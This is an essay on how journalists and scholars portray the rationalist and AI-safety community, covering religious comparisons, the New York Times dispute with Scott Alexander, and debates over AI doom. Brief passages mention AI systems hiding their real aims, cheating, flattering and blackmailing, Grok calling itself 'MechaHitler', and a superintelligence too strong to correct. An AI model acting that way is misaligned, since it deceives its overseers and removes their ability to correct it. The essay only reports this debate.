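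Some life-extension groups describe themselves in religious terms. Peter Ward's *The Price of Immortality* (2022), a journalist's account of the longevity business and the people around it, starts at the Church of Perpetual Life in Florida. Saul Kent, whose mother's head Alcor had frozen, co-founded the church. Its name is a reason to look for worship and obedience there, but doesn't prove that the group has either.

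Aleks Krotoski, a broadcaster and social scientist, is more worried about power. Her publisher, Penguin, says *The Immortalists* (2025) takes her from the "cult fringes" to the heartlands of government. She meets radical life extensionists who use their teenage son's blood for transfusions and billionaires who want to found new countries. Krotoski blames "engineer's syndrome", the belief that the right technical fix can solve any complex problem. Vilanova (2026) describes Krotoski's interviewees as a "privileged few", so the book is probably a better guide to people who pay for this research than to people who only hope it works.

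A reviewer in the New Statesman (2025) called fasting, antioxidant smoothies and shots of olive oil the rituals of "a new church of eternal life". Greg Epstein uses "religion" about technology in a similarly broad way. But a person can have these habits without belonging to any group, and millions of people with no interest in living for ever have them too.

People Unlimited, in Scottsdale, Arizona, is a much closer match. Its members believe that they are already physically immortal, and they still believed it after their founder died. *There is Mind All Over the Body* (Cohen, 2021), a doctoral thesis in religious studies, explains that members can do this because they treat immortality both as a future they already live in and as work they must never stop doing. They say that "every death is a suicide". By that reasoning, a death shows only that the person stopped doing the work, and it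 doesn't disprove the teaching.

Cohen also studied Alcor, in the same city. Cryonicists there accept that they will die and prepare for it. The two groups want the same thing but hold nearly opposite beliefs about death, a good reason not to judge either by the other. Cohen's acknowledgements thank past as well as current members of People Unlimited, so he talked to people who had left. O'Connell and Krotoski had much less opportunity to do that because they were travelling.

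### Secular immortality

The anthropologist Abou Farman spent time with American cryonicists and other immortalists before they became fashionable in Silicon Valley. In *On Not Dying* (2020), he calls their hope "secular immortality", the idea that technology could let a person exist indefinitely, with no soul, heaven or God.

Public Books' *Can Anthropology Look to the Future?* sets out the reasoning behind cryonics. On this view, everything, including a mind, is fundamentally information. Your memories and character are a pattern in your brain, which may survive in frozen tissue even when the tissue is badly damaged. Future technicians could then repair the brain or copy the pattern into a computer, so someone stored in Alcor's liquid nitrogen is "deanimated" rather than dead. Legally that person is dead, but doctors find death hard to define, and the moment of death depends partly on what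 the state has decided.

Farman thinks this hope appeals to secular people because of a problem in secularism. They believe their lives have meaning but the universe has none, and that the future is open but their part in it is short. Religion used to deal with these matters, and immortalists now use science to do so. Some even expect intelligence to spread until the cosmos itself can think. Public Books compares this replacement of religion by science to the legal rule that someone who occupies abandoned land for long enough becomes its owner. The new owner is a different person from the old one, and Farman similarly rejects the idea that secularism is secretly religious.

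The anthropologist Jean Langford agrees only in part. In *Biopolitics In Extremis*, she argues that the immortalists' idea of a self that can leave its body comes from religions that place God outside the world. She also questions why anyone should pay to be frozen if the person who wakes up is someone else. She finds the book more an analysis of ideas than an ethnography, with the immortalists mostly representing intellectual positions. It therefore explains well why someone would sign up with Alcor but is less useful on how members treat one another.

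Russian transhumanists make the comparison harder still. In the nineteenth century Nikolai Fedorov, a devout Orthodox librarian, wanted humanity to use science to resurrect all its ancestors. Many of his successors are openly spiritual, and less individualistic than American transhumanists. *Freeze, die, come to life* (Bernstein, 2015) describes them arguing among themselves about religion and quarrelling with the Orthodox Church. Calling transhumanism religious or secular therefore means taking a side in a dispute that transhumanists haven't settled.

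### Believing with a wink

Dorien Zandbergen spent twelve months in the Bay Area between 2005 and 2008, moving between hackers and New Age "hippies". In Savage Minds' *Hackers, Hippies, and the Techno-Spiritualities of Silicon Valley*, she calls their shared culture "New Edge". Many of its members think that humanity is evolving towards a moment when all intelligence will fuse into one. They pursue this through meditation, ecstatic dance and electronic gadgets, and they celebrate at Burning Man.

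Zandbergen watched people take part in rituals, which is better evidence than a religious-sounding phrase in a book, but the participants knew that they were performing rituals. Her interviewees had read anthropology, and she eventually began photographing their bookshelves. They described their own festival with terms such as "liminality", the in-between stage of a rite of passage. In her view, they believed willingly while knowing that they were pretending. Some earlier ethnographers had missed this and described Burning Man as a place of pure religious authenticity.

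The same caution applies to the rationalists' winter solstice, where a person can sing about the end of the world and only partly mean it. But irony doesn't make people safe. Zandbergen found that Burning Man appealed to people who distrusted governments and companies because people they knew or could get to know had made the environment, including the drugs, and so they could give themselves over to it. Members of Black Lotus, Brent Dill's Burning Man camp, trusted him.

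### Apocalyptic AI

In *Apocalyptic AI*, Robert Geraci (2008), a professor of religious studies, identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypses: believers feel alienated from the world as it is, long for a heavenly world to replace it, and expect to live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular books by Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, and he calls this set of beliefs "Apocalyptic AI". In the books, the alienation comes from having a body that learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies, and uploading would supply both the new world and the new body. Both men also expect computers to bring back the dead by simulating them.

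In these books, evolution takes the place of God. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, stresses that their writers consider the outcome both inevitable and good. That description fits Kurzweil very well, but it fits Soares rather badly. Soares hopes for a similar paradise but thinks people will probably never reach it, and he knows of nothing in the universe that is bound to save them.

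Geraci's 2010 book draws on interviews with roboticists, AI researchers and devotees of the online game Second Life, according to Oxford University Press. But its parallels with scripture come from the books of Moravec, who once emailed Geraci that he was too busy making the future happen to talk about it. Geraci's best example of religious practice comes from Japan, where Shinto priests performed rites when factories installed their first robots and the workers brought flowers. The workers' rituals were not tied to apocalyptic beliefs like those of Kurzweil's readers, who mostly have no rituals.

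In 2016 the anthropologist Beth Singler attended a two-day transhumanist conference in Britain, where 50 or 60 people, most of them young men, discussed how technology might end suffering. In a session for newcomers, she suggested that the organisers' search for the ultimate ground of goodness sounded rather like theology, which they firmly denied. She sees effective altruists' pledge to donate a tenth of their income as a secular tithe, though it isn't legally binding.

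Singler also read LessWrong's discussions of Roko's basilisk, a hypothetical AI that would punish people for not having helped to create it. Some members said they had heard the same story at Sunday school. Yudkowsky said the original post had done some readers psychological harm, and he banned the subject. A founder forbidding an idea as dangerous is one of the more church-like events in the community's history, though moderators of ordinary forums also delete posts, and the ban probably made the basilisk famous.

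### What a likeness to religion can show

The most striking parallels with religion, salvation and the end times, come almost entirely from books and interviews. Horn's abstinence, the dancing at Burning Man and the pledge are things that people did, but in different groups, and no single observer saw them all in the same place. Conversion is rarer in these accounts than one might expect, and the best example is a boy reading a paperback. Adam Becker was referring to the parallels in ideas when he called the movement a religion. Those parallels are real, but they aren't evidence about how its members live.

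They are also weak evidence about whether the beliefs are true. In 2010 Geraci wrote that the promises of Apocalyptic AI matter "whether or not they are plausible". In 2018 he went further in *Engineering Prophecies*, arguing that the connections with religious prophecy "call into question the likelihood" of godlike machines and immortal robot bodies. He pointed out that no apocalyptic vision has yet come true, and concluded that people have little reason to believe the latest one.

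This is a fair reason to begin with doubt, since people who announce that the world is about to be transformed have a terrible record, but it can't replace looking at the evidence. Georges Lemaître, who proposed what became the Big Bang theory, was a Catholic priest, and some physicists disliked his idea because it sounded like Genesis, but astronomers settled the matter by observation. The record of past predictions also can't include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. Geraci's other objections, that exponential growth can't last and that forecasters ignore economic limits, are better because they address the technology itself.

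Transhumanists' denials that they are religious don't settle much either. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan asked Yudkowsky whether he was religious in any way. Yudkowsky said no, and added that humanity should simply say "Oops" about religion. Critics who think transhumanism is religion in denial can count that answer as further proof, but then no answer could count against them. Public Books calls this way of arguing a "dismissive trap".

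A group can resemble a religion without controlling its members. Most churchgoers can miss a few Sundays, or stop going altogether, and lose very little. Leverage Research had no god or scripture, but it became much harder to leave. At People Unlimited, the saying that every death is a suicide is more worrying than the doctrine of immortality. The person to ask about that saying would be a member who has just been diagnosed with cancer.

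## How access and distrust of reporters shape the accounts

A member of People Unlimited who had cancer would need to trust a stranger before answering such a question, and many rationalists don't trust reporters. Some readers think an author has to get close to the community to understand it, while others think closeness makes authors lenient. A critic who keeps a distance may stay independent or may end up caricaturing the community. The best-documented case is the community's quarrel with The New York Times, because both sides have explained themselves in public.

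### The planned article and the name

In June 2020 Cade Metz, a technology reporter at The New York Times, was working on an article about Scott Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, partly because several rationalists had been right about COVID-19 very early. That month, Scott Aaronson wrote in *Pseudonymity as a trivial concession to genius* that he had known and trusted Metz from Metz's reporting on quantum computing. In *Archive for February, 2021*, Aaronson (2021) recalls spending many hours answering Metz's questions and just as many urging rationalists to talk to him. Some refused, and a few were livid that Aaronson had given a reporter their email addresses.

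"Scott Alexander" is the blogger's first and middle name. Metz had found his surname and told him the article would include it. According to Alexander, quoted in 200 Proof Liberals' *SSC vs. NYT* (2020), Metz said this was the newspaper's policy and that he couldn't change it. Alexander, a psychiatrist, thought patients would find it harder to work with him if they could read his daily opinions. He also feared for his job and his housemates' safety.

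So Alexander took down the entire blog. He left a single post in its place, which began, "I kind of deleted the blog. Sorry," as Lewis-Kraus (2020) quoted it in The New Yorker. There he accused the newspaper of "doxxing random bloggers for clicks", according to Reason's *The New York Times's Inconsistent Standards Drove Slate Star Codex To Self-Cancel*. To dox someone is to publish their identity against their will. Alexander says 513,000 people read the post. More than 7,500 signed *DontDoxScottAlexander.com*, a petition that asked the editors only to respect his request.

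Metz later defended the decision by saying that he had needed less than five minutes to find the name. But Alexander was worried that patients, who already knew his full name, would search for it and find an article in The New York Times that would lead them to the blog. Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says* points out that the policy wasn't absolute, since the newspaper had recently let people in roughly similar situations stay anonymous. Lewis-Kraus wrote a long article without using the surname. It mostly criticised Silicon Valley's overreaction, but the economist David Friedman, in *New Yorker Article on the Slate Star Codex Controversy*, still found it "reasonably fair".

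Alexander left his job so that the dispute wouldn't affect his colleagues. In January 2021 he started a new blog, Astral Codex Ten, and gave his full name, Scott Siskind, so that nobody could threaten to reveal it again.

### The published article and its defenders

The New York Times published *Silicon Valley’s Safe Space* on 13 February 2021. Metz had dropped the early warnings about COVID-19 from the article and now presented the blog as a way to understand how Silicon Valley thinks. He quoted a researcher who worried that extremist views were trickling from the blog into the technology industry.

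Metz wrote that Alexander had "aligned himself" in one post with Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, and in the next sentence gave Murray's view that Black people are genetically less intelligent. Alexander replied in *Statement on New York Times Article* that the post had nothing to do with race. He had agreed with Murray that an unemployed trucker in his fifties probably can't retrain as a programmer, and that the government should guarantee poor people an income. Metz also reported that Alexander had compared some feminists to Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. By 2017, Alexander had crossed out that line and added a note asking people to stop quoting it out of context.

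Aaronson found no false statements in the article but complained that "you could make anything sound shady with this exact same rhetorical toolkit". Other writers objected that Metz had misjudged the readership. Slow Boring's *In defense of interesting writing on controversial topics* noted that it included several well-known newspaper columnists, and Noahpinion's *Silicon Valley isn’t full of fascists* said the article encouraged a mistaken belief that the industry is right-wing. Newcomer's *Weekend reading*, written by a technology reporter, agreed with both pieces but said they contradicted Metz less than their writers supposed.

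Metz defended his reporting in March 2024 to Zack M. Davis, a rationalist who has also criticised the community. In *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*, he tells Davis that what he wrote was true and that he had done much more reporting than he could print. That may be so, but readers had only the two posts he cited, and those don't support the connection he drew between them.

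The two men also argued about Kelsey Piper, a journalist close to the community. Metz had written that she thought it could be unfair to discuss both critics and supporters, and that she wanted him to prove statistically which side was right. Piper told Davis that she and Metz had been discussing whether the blog was a "gateway" to right-wing extremism, and that she had suggested he look at its annual reader survey to find out. Metz says he checked the passage with her before publication and she objected only afterwards. On either account, Metz thought fairness meant letting each side speak, while Piper wanted reporters to find out which side was correct when data could settle the question.

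Alexander believes the newspaper misrepresented him to punish him for the protest, and says that people "in the know" had warned him it would. Elizabeth Spiers, a former newspaper editor who subscribed to Alexander's new blog, calls this absurd in *My New Band Is*. She argues that reporters work on half a dozen stories at once and have no time for vendettas, and that people new to press coverage notice only the parts they dislike. She has her own quarrel with the technology industry, because a technology billionaire spent $10 million to close Gawker, which she co-founded.

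Spiers goes too far when she says that people at the newspaper were "not thinking about Scott or the site at all", since Metz told Davis they had held "countless discussions" about the name. But nobody has produced evidence of revenge, and there is a simpler explanation for the change of subject. One rationalist recalled that on 1 June, about three weeks before the blog disappeared, Metz asked about the community's links with Silicon Valley. The protest then drew in half a million readers and many prominent technologists. Metz says it made Alexander's influence "super clear", and he ended up writing about that influence.

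### "Don't talk to journalists"

Rationalists distrusted reporters well before 2020. A member had warned others that Chivers would write a hatchet job, and befriendjamin says in *Call Them Rationalists* that many in the community derided Sam Frank's 2015 article about them, "Come With Us If You Want to Live". The dispute turned this distrust into advice, and Davis told Metz that people in his circles said, "Don't talk to journalists." Some of them later said they meant only Metz, whom they considered "unusually hostile and untrustworthy".

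On 13 February 2021, Aaronson wrote that he would talk to Metz again, even after the article. By 15 February, his readers had persuaded him that this would reward bad journalism, though he would still talk to other reporters. A commenter on Davis's interview warned members never to speak to a journalist without getting help first, because an expert could learn too much from their faces. Another commenter had talked to Metz in 2020 and found it "frustrating and pointless" rather than dangerous.

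Most members seem to choose which reporters they talk to. Davis and his friends thought The New Yorker's articles of 2020 and 2024 were much fairer than Metz's. SFist notes that Yudkowsky and Anna Salamon both gave quotes to The New York Times for Christopher Beam's July 2025 article on the Zizians. In September 2025 Metz told Davis that he was preparing a profile of Yudkowsky, but the newspaper gave the story to his colleague Kevin Roose. When Davis asked whether Yudkowsky had agreed to talk to Roose and not to Metz, Metz declined to comment.

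Metz says that almost every day someone tells him they won't talk to him, which he calls "cult-like behavior". Michael Vassar, who once ran MIRI, told him the refusals were a response to being attacked. Metz's explanation is weaker, since film stars and oil companies also avoid reporters who have embarrassed them. It would be more worrying if members punished one another for talking. People who had supported Davis's writing did criticise him for meeting Metz, but Davis kept meeting him and posting the transcripts on LessWrong, where some readers thanked him and others told him to stop.

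### Metz writes about Lighthaven

In August 2025, Metz wrote about the rationalists again in a New York Times article headlined "The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion". He opened it by calling Lighthaven a "temple to the pursuit of artificial intelligence". Readers disagreed about its tone. SFist found it so gentle, and its omission of the Zizians so odd, that it wondered whether a rationalist had called in a favour. The Nerd Reich's *Tech cult compound rises in Berkeley* quoted the same opening under a much harsher headline. One rationalist thought Metz had pushed the religious angle "ridiculously hard".

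Eight days after Metz's article came out, Davis asked him about the phrase "near-religious concerns" in *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*. Davis said that "concerns" alone would have told readers just as much. He objected even more to an audio commentary in which Metz called the case for human-level AI "an argument based on faith". Davis said that people who estimate a probability from evidence may be wrong, but they aren't making a leap of faith. Metz replied that nobody knows how to build such a machine, and that he has to write plainly for readers who know nothing about the subject. Davis said he would have been happy with an article that put it that way.

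A commenter suggested that rationalists and the newspaper's readers also understand the word "religious" differently. Rationalists take it to mean that a belief lacks evidence, but many of the readers are religious themselves and might take it to mean that the believers feel a strong duty, expect the end of the world and work together.

On 2 October Metz met Davis, Vassar and the former MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor in a Bay Area coffee shop, and Davis published a transcript of that conversation too. Vassar and Davis complained that Metz kept saying "I get it" when he clearly didn't. Vassar wanted to use chatbots as a neutral witness to what everyone had said.

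Metz told Taylor and Davis that members of the community often compare it to a religion but get upset when he prints an outsider making the same comparison. Davis had made it himself in his diary at 17. Taylor answered that rationalists, unlike Mormons, offer arguments that a non-believer can check. Davis accepted the comparison as sociology, but said a reader can open the Sequences and see whether Yudkowsky appeals to experiments or to revelation. Metz said that parts of the Sequences seemed almost mystical and that followers argue over what they mean. Davis agreed that arguing over a founding text is like religion, and Taylor agreed about the mysticism.

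Davis had made a better argument in an email that August. If people join because AI offers them salvation, then Ray Kurzweil, who promises immortality by a set date, should have attracted the larger movement. Davis thinks Yudkowsky had more influence because he taught a way of reasoning that engineers found credible. Metz's comparison with religion doesn't explain that difference. Davis's explanation doesn't rule out religious feeling, though, because people can join because an argument persuades them and stay because they enjoy singing together.

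Late in the conversation, Davis said that the movement had set out to make people saner and had turned into a "doomsday cult", though he added that doomsday was still real. Metz asked why it had become a doomsday cult. Vassar objected, "You don't get to do that!" Metz said he was only using Davis's words, which was true, but he had left out Davis's point that doomsday was still real. Metz asked again a few minutes later.

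Metz also learned things at the meeting that a friendlier visitor might not have. Taylor told him that either Salamon or Nate Soares, both senior people, had once said that humanity would have no chance without Yudkowsky personally. She couldn't remember which, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests charismatic authority more strongly than anything in Becker's book.

All three of Metz's companions are unhappy with the community as it is now. Vassar said it had stopped thinking when it became respectable, and Taylor called parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's book propaganda. When contented members refuse to meet Metz, he is left with people like these, so a boycott meant to prevent hostile coverage probably makes his sources more critical.

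### Does the verdict follow from access?

| Account | Access | Relation to the people described | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Connell | Visits and interviews | Outsider who shared their fear of death | Resembles religion; undecided about AI |
| Artus | Visits and interviews in London | Student anthropologist | Sincere people facing an endless moral demand |
| Chivers | Meetups and interviews | Liked the ideas beforehand | Not a cult |
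| Taylor | Worked at MIRI for two years | Former insider | Real harm, but "cult" is the wrong charge |
| Lewis | A year around Bankman-Fried | Outsider, soon charmed | Bankman-Fried was sincere |
| Faux | Interviews before and after the crash | Outsider | Bankman-Fried was one swindler among many |
| Gleiberman | Online documents only, by choice | Outside researcher | Real agenda "hidden in plain sight" |
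| Ahmed and colleagues | Mainly websites and forums | Outside researchers, critical | AI safety judges its own work |
| Torres | A decade as a believer | Former insider, now an opponent | Dangerous cult |
| Ough | Bostrom and many of his staff | Sympathetic outsider | Gifted, eccentric, badly run institute |
| Taillandier and colleagues | 217 interviews | Outside researchers | Two conflicting ideals of philanthropy |
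| Becker | Some leading thinkers; executives refused | Opponent | False beliefs that resemble religion |
| Ratliff | About two years on the Zizians | Outsider | No single explanation |
| Brennan | Ten interviews, some with friends | Member | Healthy community, a few harmful groups |
| Metz | Many interviews, many refusals | Outsider whom members distrust | Close to a religion |
| Laurenson | Sixteen interviews with Leverage's founder | Friend of former staff | Mostly ordinary causes; no ruling on "cult" |

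Chivers, Ough, Lewis and Laurenson got close to their subjects and wrote about them kindly. Gleiberman and Ahmed worked mainly from texts and were critical. From these examples alone, access would seem to make authors lenient.

Close access did not always produce a sympathetic account. Torres had the longest access of anyone in the table and reached the harshest verdict. Taylor worked at the centre of the community and described serious harm there. Yudkowsky gave an interview to Becker but not to Chivers, yet Becker was much harsher. Faux questioned Bankman-Fried at length and still condemned him. Artus and Taillandier's team met effective altruists in person and became neither advocates nor opponents, perhaps because academics can publish a description without a verdict.

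The verdicts also concern different things. Chivers was judging ideas and Brennan was mostly judging households, so they could both be right. Access affects what authors know much more reliably than it affects whether they approve. Nobody working only from forum posts would have learned about the screams through the walls at Leverage. Gleiberman, working from her desk, traced the grants between dozens of organisations, which a guest at Leverage is unlikely to have done.

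### Which came first

When a writer with good access produces a sympathetic account, the sympathy may have come before the access. Chivers already liked the ideas, and Alexander trusted him enough to take a chance that he would be fair. If members let in only writers they expect to like them, friendly books are mainly evidence of how well members choose writers.

Authors may also grow friendly with their subjects after they get access, as Chivers and Lewis both did. Bankman-Fried fooled Faux too at first, and Faux still had access to him after the crash. But by then Faux also had evidence that customers' money was missing, and his book was damning.

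Critics may rely on texts because nobody will talk to them. The executives would not talk to Becker, but Gleiberman chose not to ask for interviews.

To separate these causes, a researcher would need to know what each author thought before meeting anyone in the community, and articles written before the visit would help. If authors' opinions stay the same afterwards, members are probably choosing authors who already like them. If the opinions become warmer, the visits are probably changing them. Chivers started out warm and became warmer, so both may have happened. A list of everyone who asked MIRI or Lighthaven for an interview, and the answers they got, would show how much the choice depends on an author's earlier work, but no organisation seems to have published one.

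Mistakes and omissions would be better evidence than tone of how access affects an account. If distance leads to caricature, remote authors should get more facts wrong or quote more lines out of context, as Metz did with Murray. If closeness leads to leniency, friendly authors should leave out damaging facts that other people later establish. Habryka's complaint that Laurenson left out Leverage's spying is a claim of this kind, and someone could check it.

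Metz is writing a book about the community, and he told Davis that it would differ from his articles. Davis has already published hours of their conversations, so readers will be able to compare what he, Vassar and Taylor said with what Metz prints.

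## Whether it matters if the fears about AI are true

Anyone writing about the rationalist and AI safety community has to decide whether to assess its fears about AI. Chivers thought a writer should judge the ideas before the people. Becker also judged the ideas, found them false, and then asked why clever people believed them. Most of the ethnographers did not address whether the fears were true.

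### Judging the belief

The best reason for judging a belief before the behaviour it leads to is that nobody can tell how strange the behaviour is without knowing something about the danger. Suppose a man sells his house and moves his family to the hills because he expects a flood. If he lived below a cracked dam, his neighbours should probably follow him, but if he says a spaceman warned him, they will want to know who has influenced him. The same reasoning applies to people who changed careers because they expected an AI disaster.

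Clara Collier, a rationalist who worries about superintelligent AI, reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in *More Was Possible* (September 2025). Collier judged the book purely on its arguments and found them weak. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people will get only one chance to give a superintelligence the right goals, because afterwards it will be too strong to correct. Collier replies that this is true only if AI leaps very quickly from below human ability to far above it, since researchers can learn from the weaker systems if it improves gradually. The book spends two sentences of its introduction on the leap and never defends it. Yudkowsky answered that his case doesn't depend on a leap.

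The review is also evidence about the community. In it, a member publicly accused the community's founder of being unable to change his mind and reported that most AI safety researchers have important disagreements with MIRI.

An author who judges whether the fears about AI are true has to evaluate AI itself, which most journalists and anthropologists aren't qualified to do. The answer may also be irrelevant. At Leverage Research, Emily Crotteau wanted to slow down work that she thought was making people ill, and no fact about AI would have helped her.

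### Arguing that the belief is false

If the arguments for a belief are bad, something else must explain why people hold it. Becker's explanation was religion. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, give a more careful version in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They call Yudkowsky and Soares's method closer to theology than to science. They say the two men theorise about all-powerful beings that don't exist, rely on parables and long chains of reasoning, and make no prediction that today's AIs could refute.

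Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour as signs that AIs have "alien drives", including the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues point out that Hitler was human, and that people also cheat, flatter and blackmail. They say that suspecting a friendly AI of hiding its real aims is like suspecting a colleague who brings cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone.

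A reader on the EA Forum objected that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems, so its absence from weaker ones proves little. The objection is fair, but it implies that the theory is hard to test before it is too late. The three founders have an interest in the answer. They also warn that dismissing Yudkowsky and Soares simply by calling them religious leaders is unfair, and they try to answer the arguments first.

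Refuting the fears about AI would not settle whether the community is a cult, because people also pick up false beliefs from newspapers and schoolbooks without joining a cult. Motives can be used to explain both belief in the danger and disbelief. In his review of the book, Alexander suggests that many people reject the danger because it would be very inconvenient if it were real. He then imagines a sceptic saying that he learned about AI in his twenties, when everyone wants a crusade, and that now he has one, he gives warnings about falling sperm counts only a brief look. Both explanations could be right, but neither is evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

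Alexander thinks it is sometimes reasonable to ignore alarming predictions. Fear of overpopulation led to the forced sterilisation of millions of people, and the disaster never came. But the habit of ignoring such predictions also kept Americans from preparing for COVID-19 while it was still confined to China.

### Setting the question aside

Anthropologists have good reasons for not judging whether their subjects' beliefs are true. E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who lived among the Azande of central Africa in the 1920s, didn't believe in witches, but he explained how sensible people could use the idea to account for misfortune and settle quarrels. Proving that witches don't exist would have taught his readers very little about the Azande.

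The sociologist David Bloor argued in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976) that scholars should look for the same kinds of causes behind true beliefs as behind false ones. An ethnographer who followed Bloor would ask how friends, salaries and prestige affect AI researchers who aren't worried as well as those who are. This approach is useful for authors who are tempted to think that only other people's opinions need explaining.

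Evidence can be one of the causes of people's fears about AI. A researcher may have become more afraid this year because her colleagues did, or because she watched an AI do something that it couldn't do last year. An ethnographer who refuses to consider what the AI can do will overestimate her colleagues' influence. The ethnography of effective altruists that Holly Elmore requested has the same difficulty. It could show which beliefs are rewarded, but somebody would still have to check whether they're correct.

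### What the observers reported in 1954

People associate the phrase "doomsday cult" with a well-known prediction about what members will do when the world doesn't end. The prediction comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. The book became what Lyman, in The Spectator, calls "scripture in the field of psychology".

Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that she received messages from extraterrestrials. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers would rescue her followers first. The psychologists and several paid observers pretended to believe this and joined the group. On the night of the 20th, the followers removed all metal from their clothes, practised a password ("I left my hat at home") and waited, but nobody came. Before dawn, Martin announced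 a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the book, followers who had avoided reporters then began telephoning them.

Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that contradict each other or the facts. Someone who has given up a job for a prophecy finds it painful to admit that the prophecy was wrong. If their friends still believe, inventing an excuse and then winning converts is easier, since each new believer makes the excuse seem more likely. The psychologists thought this would happen only when people held a belief firmly, had made sacrifices for it that were hard to undo, and had other believers around them. The belief also had to be specific enough for events to refute it, and the believers had to recognise that events had done so.

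### What the archive contained

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared the book with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and magazines of the time, and concluded that its main claims are false and that the psychologists knew it. Martin's group had been recruiting for months. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of her closest followers, had sent out an announcement of the flood. The book says nobody published it, but Kelly found it in a September 1954 magazine. The psychologists' notes describe members making "a vigorous attempt to sell those kids" on the prophecy when five teenagers visited. The book also treats similar events differently. Members taught a cemetery plot salesman for more than an hour in early December, and the psychologists counted this as part of a quiet period. But when members taught an airman for an hour and a half on December 18, after a saucer had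 failed to arrive, the psychologists used it to illustrate a recruiting drive.

The belief didn't last either. The group broke up, and in 1955 Martin told a magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up. She went on channelling messages for decades, but the 24 volumes of her teachings that her later followers compiled contain no defence of the prophecy.

The observers had also taken a very active part in the group. Martin's followers treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him "Brother Henry". When no saucer came, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked him for help with his doubts. Laughead replied that he had "cut every bridge" and couldn't let himself doubt. Riecken went back in and declared his faith restored. This cheered Martin, who then wrote the message about the light. Another observer, Liz Williams,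 invented a dream about being saved from a flood and faked messages from space. When a psychologist came to check on the Laugheads' children, Williams told her to stop investigating.

Kelly's evidence about recruitment and misconduct is very strong. His evidence about belief is a little weaker, because he found no record that the Laugheads ever formally recanted. Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief for its article *Alarm Bells Went Off* that the leaders' commitment to UFOs in general had deepened. Kelly answers that only belief in this particular prophecy should count, because the psychologists used that standard when they discussed older religious movements. Laughead's speech is still a good description of dissonance, even though Riecken prompted it.

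Cognitive dissonance theory doesn't depend on one flying-saucer group. QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a column that Cindy Harmon-Jones co-wrote, cites thousands of later experiments and points out that Festinger never said a failed prophecy would always strengthen belief, or strengthen it permanently. But the experiments have had problems. In 2024 several laboratories asked students to write essays in favour of higher tuition fees. The students' opinions moved towards what they had written, as the theory predicts, but didn't move further when the students had more choice about writing. The column replies that even the students with little choice felt fairly free.

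Rationalists enjoyed the affair. A LessWrong commenter on *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* wrote that the psychologists' own prediction had failed. The commenter said they had responded by misrepresenting the evidence and trying to win converts, which, if true, would make them a better fit for their own theory than Martin was.

### Studying people who expect a catastrophe

Researchers shouldn't assume that members of a group like this will cling to a failed forecast. Those who followed a group of Pentecostals and a Baha'i sect through failed prophecies didn't find the pattern described in the book. Kelly adds that scholars notice the groups that survive and tend to miss those that quietly dissolve.

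A researcher also needs to record how much a group recruits before the predicted date, and to decide in advance what would count as a failed prediction. Failure is harder to define for AI than for a flood. Martin named a day, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares predict what will happen if anyone builds a superintelligence, which nobody can refute until one exists. Some of their community's other forecasts can be tested. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would go from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, and Collier notes that it has spent years in between. Yudkowsky also doubted for years that neural networks would get far, and has admitted he was wrong.

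Yudkowsky's conclusion hasn't changed, which is roughly what Festinger would have expected. But many other researchers in the field read the same evidence and moved away from his view. Festinger's theory about believers who support one another in error doesn't explain that shift.

An observer's influence also depends on the size of the group. Observers posing as believers made up about a third of Martin's group, and she took their mysterious arrival as a sign that she was right. Chivers told everyone he was writing a book, and he could hardly have had that effect on a community of thousands. A reporter who secretly joined a household of eight might easily have it.

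### How opinion outside has moved

When O'Connell published his book in 2017, hardly anyone worked full-time on preventing an AI disaster. Even Becker finished his book in 2024, and AI has advanced enormously since both were written, faster than most forecasters expected. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts and experienced forecasters both gave AI less than a 10 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached it in July 2025.

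The rationalists were right to take powerful AI seriously when most people didn't. Fast progress supports their belief that powerful AI is coming, but Kurzweil shares that belief and expects AI to bring paradise. It doesn't show that an AI will turn on the people who made it.

More people outside the community now share its fears about AI. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, including the chance that it would outsmart people before anyone knew how to control it. Later that month he and hundreds of other researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. It called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton's own warning is stronger evidence of independent agreement than the statement, because he was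 a pioneer of neural networks and built his career on them while Yudkowsky was still dismissing them. Some of the statement's signers, including Jaan Tallinn, had supported the community for years.

Other experts still disagree. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adopt new tools slowly. They doubt that AI will escape human control, and would rather make society more resilient than take drastic measures against a superintelligence. An author can now use arguments like these to reject the rationalists' fear without calling anyone religious.

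### What agreement can settle

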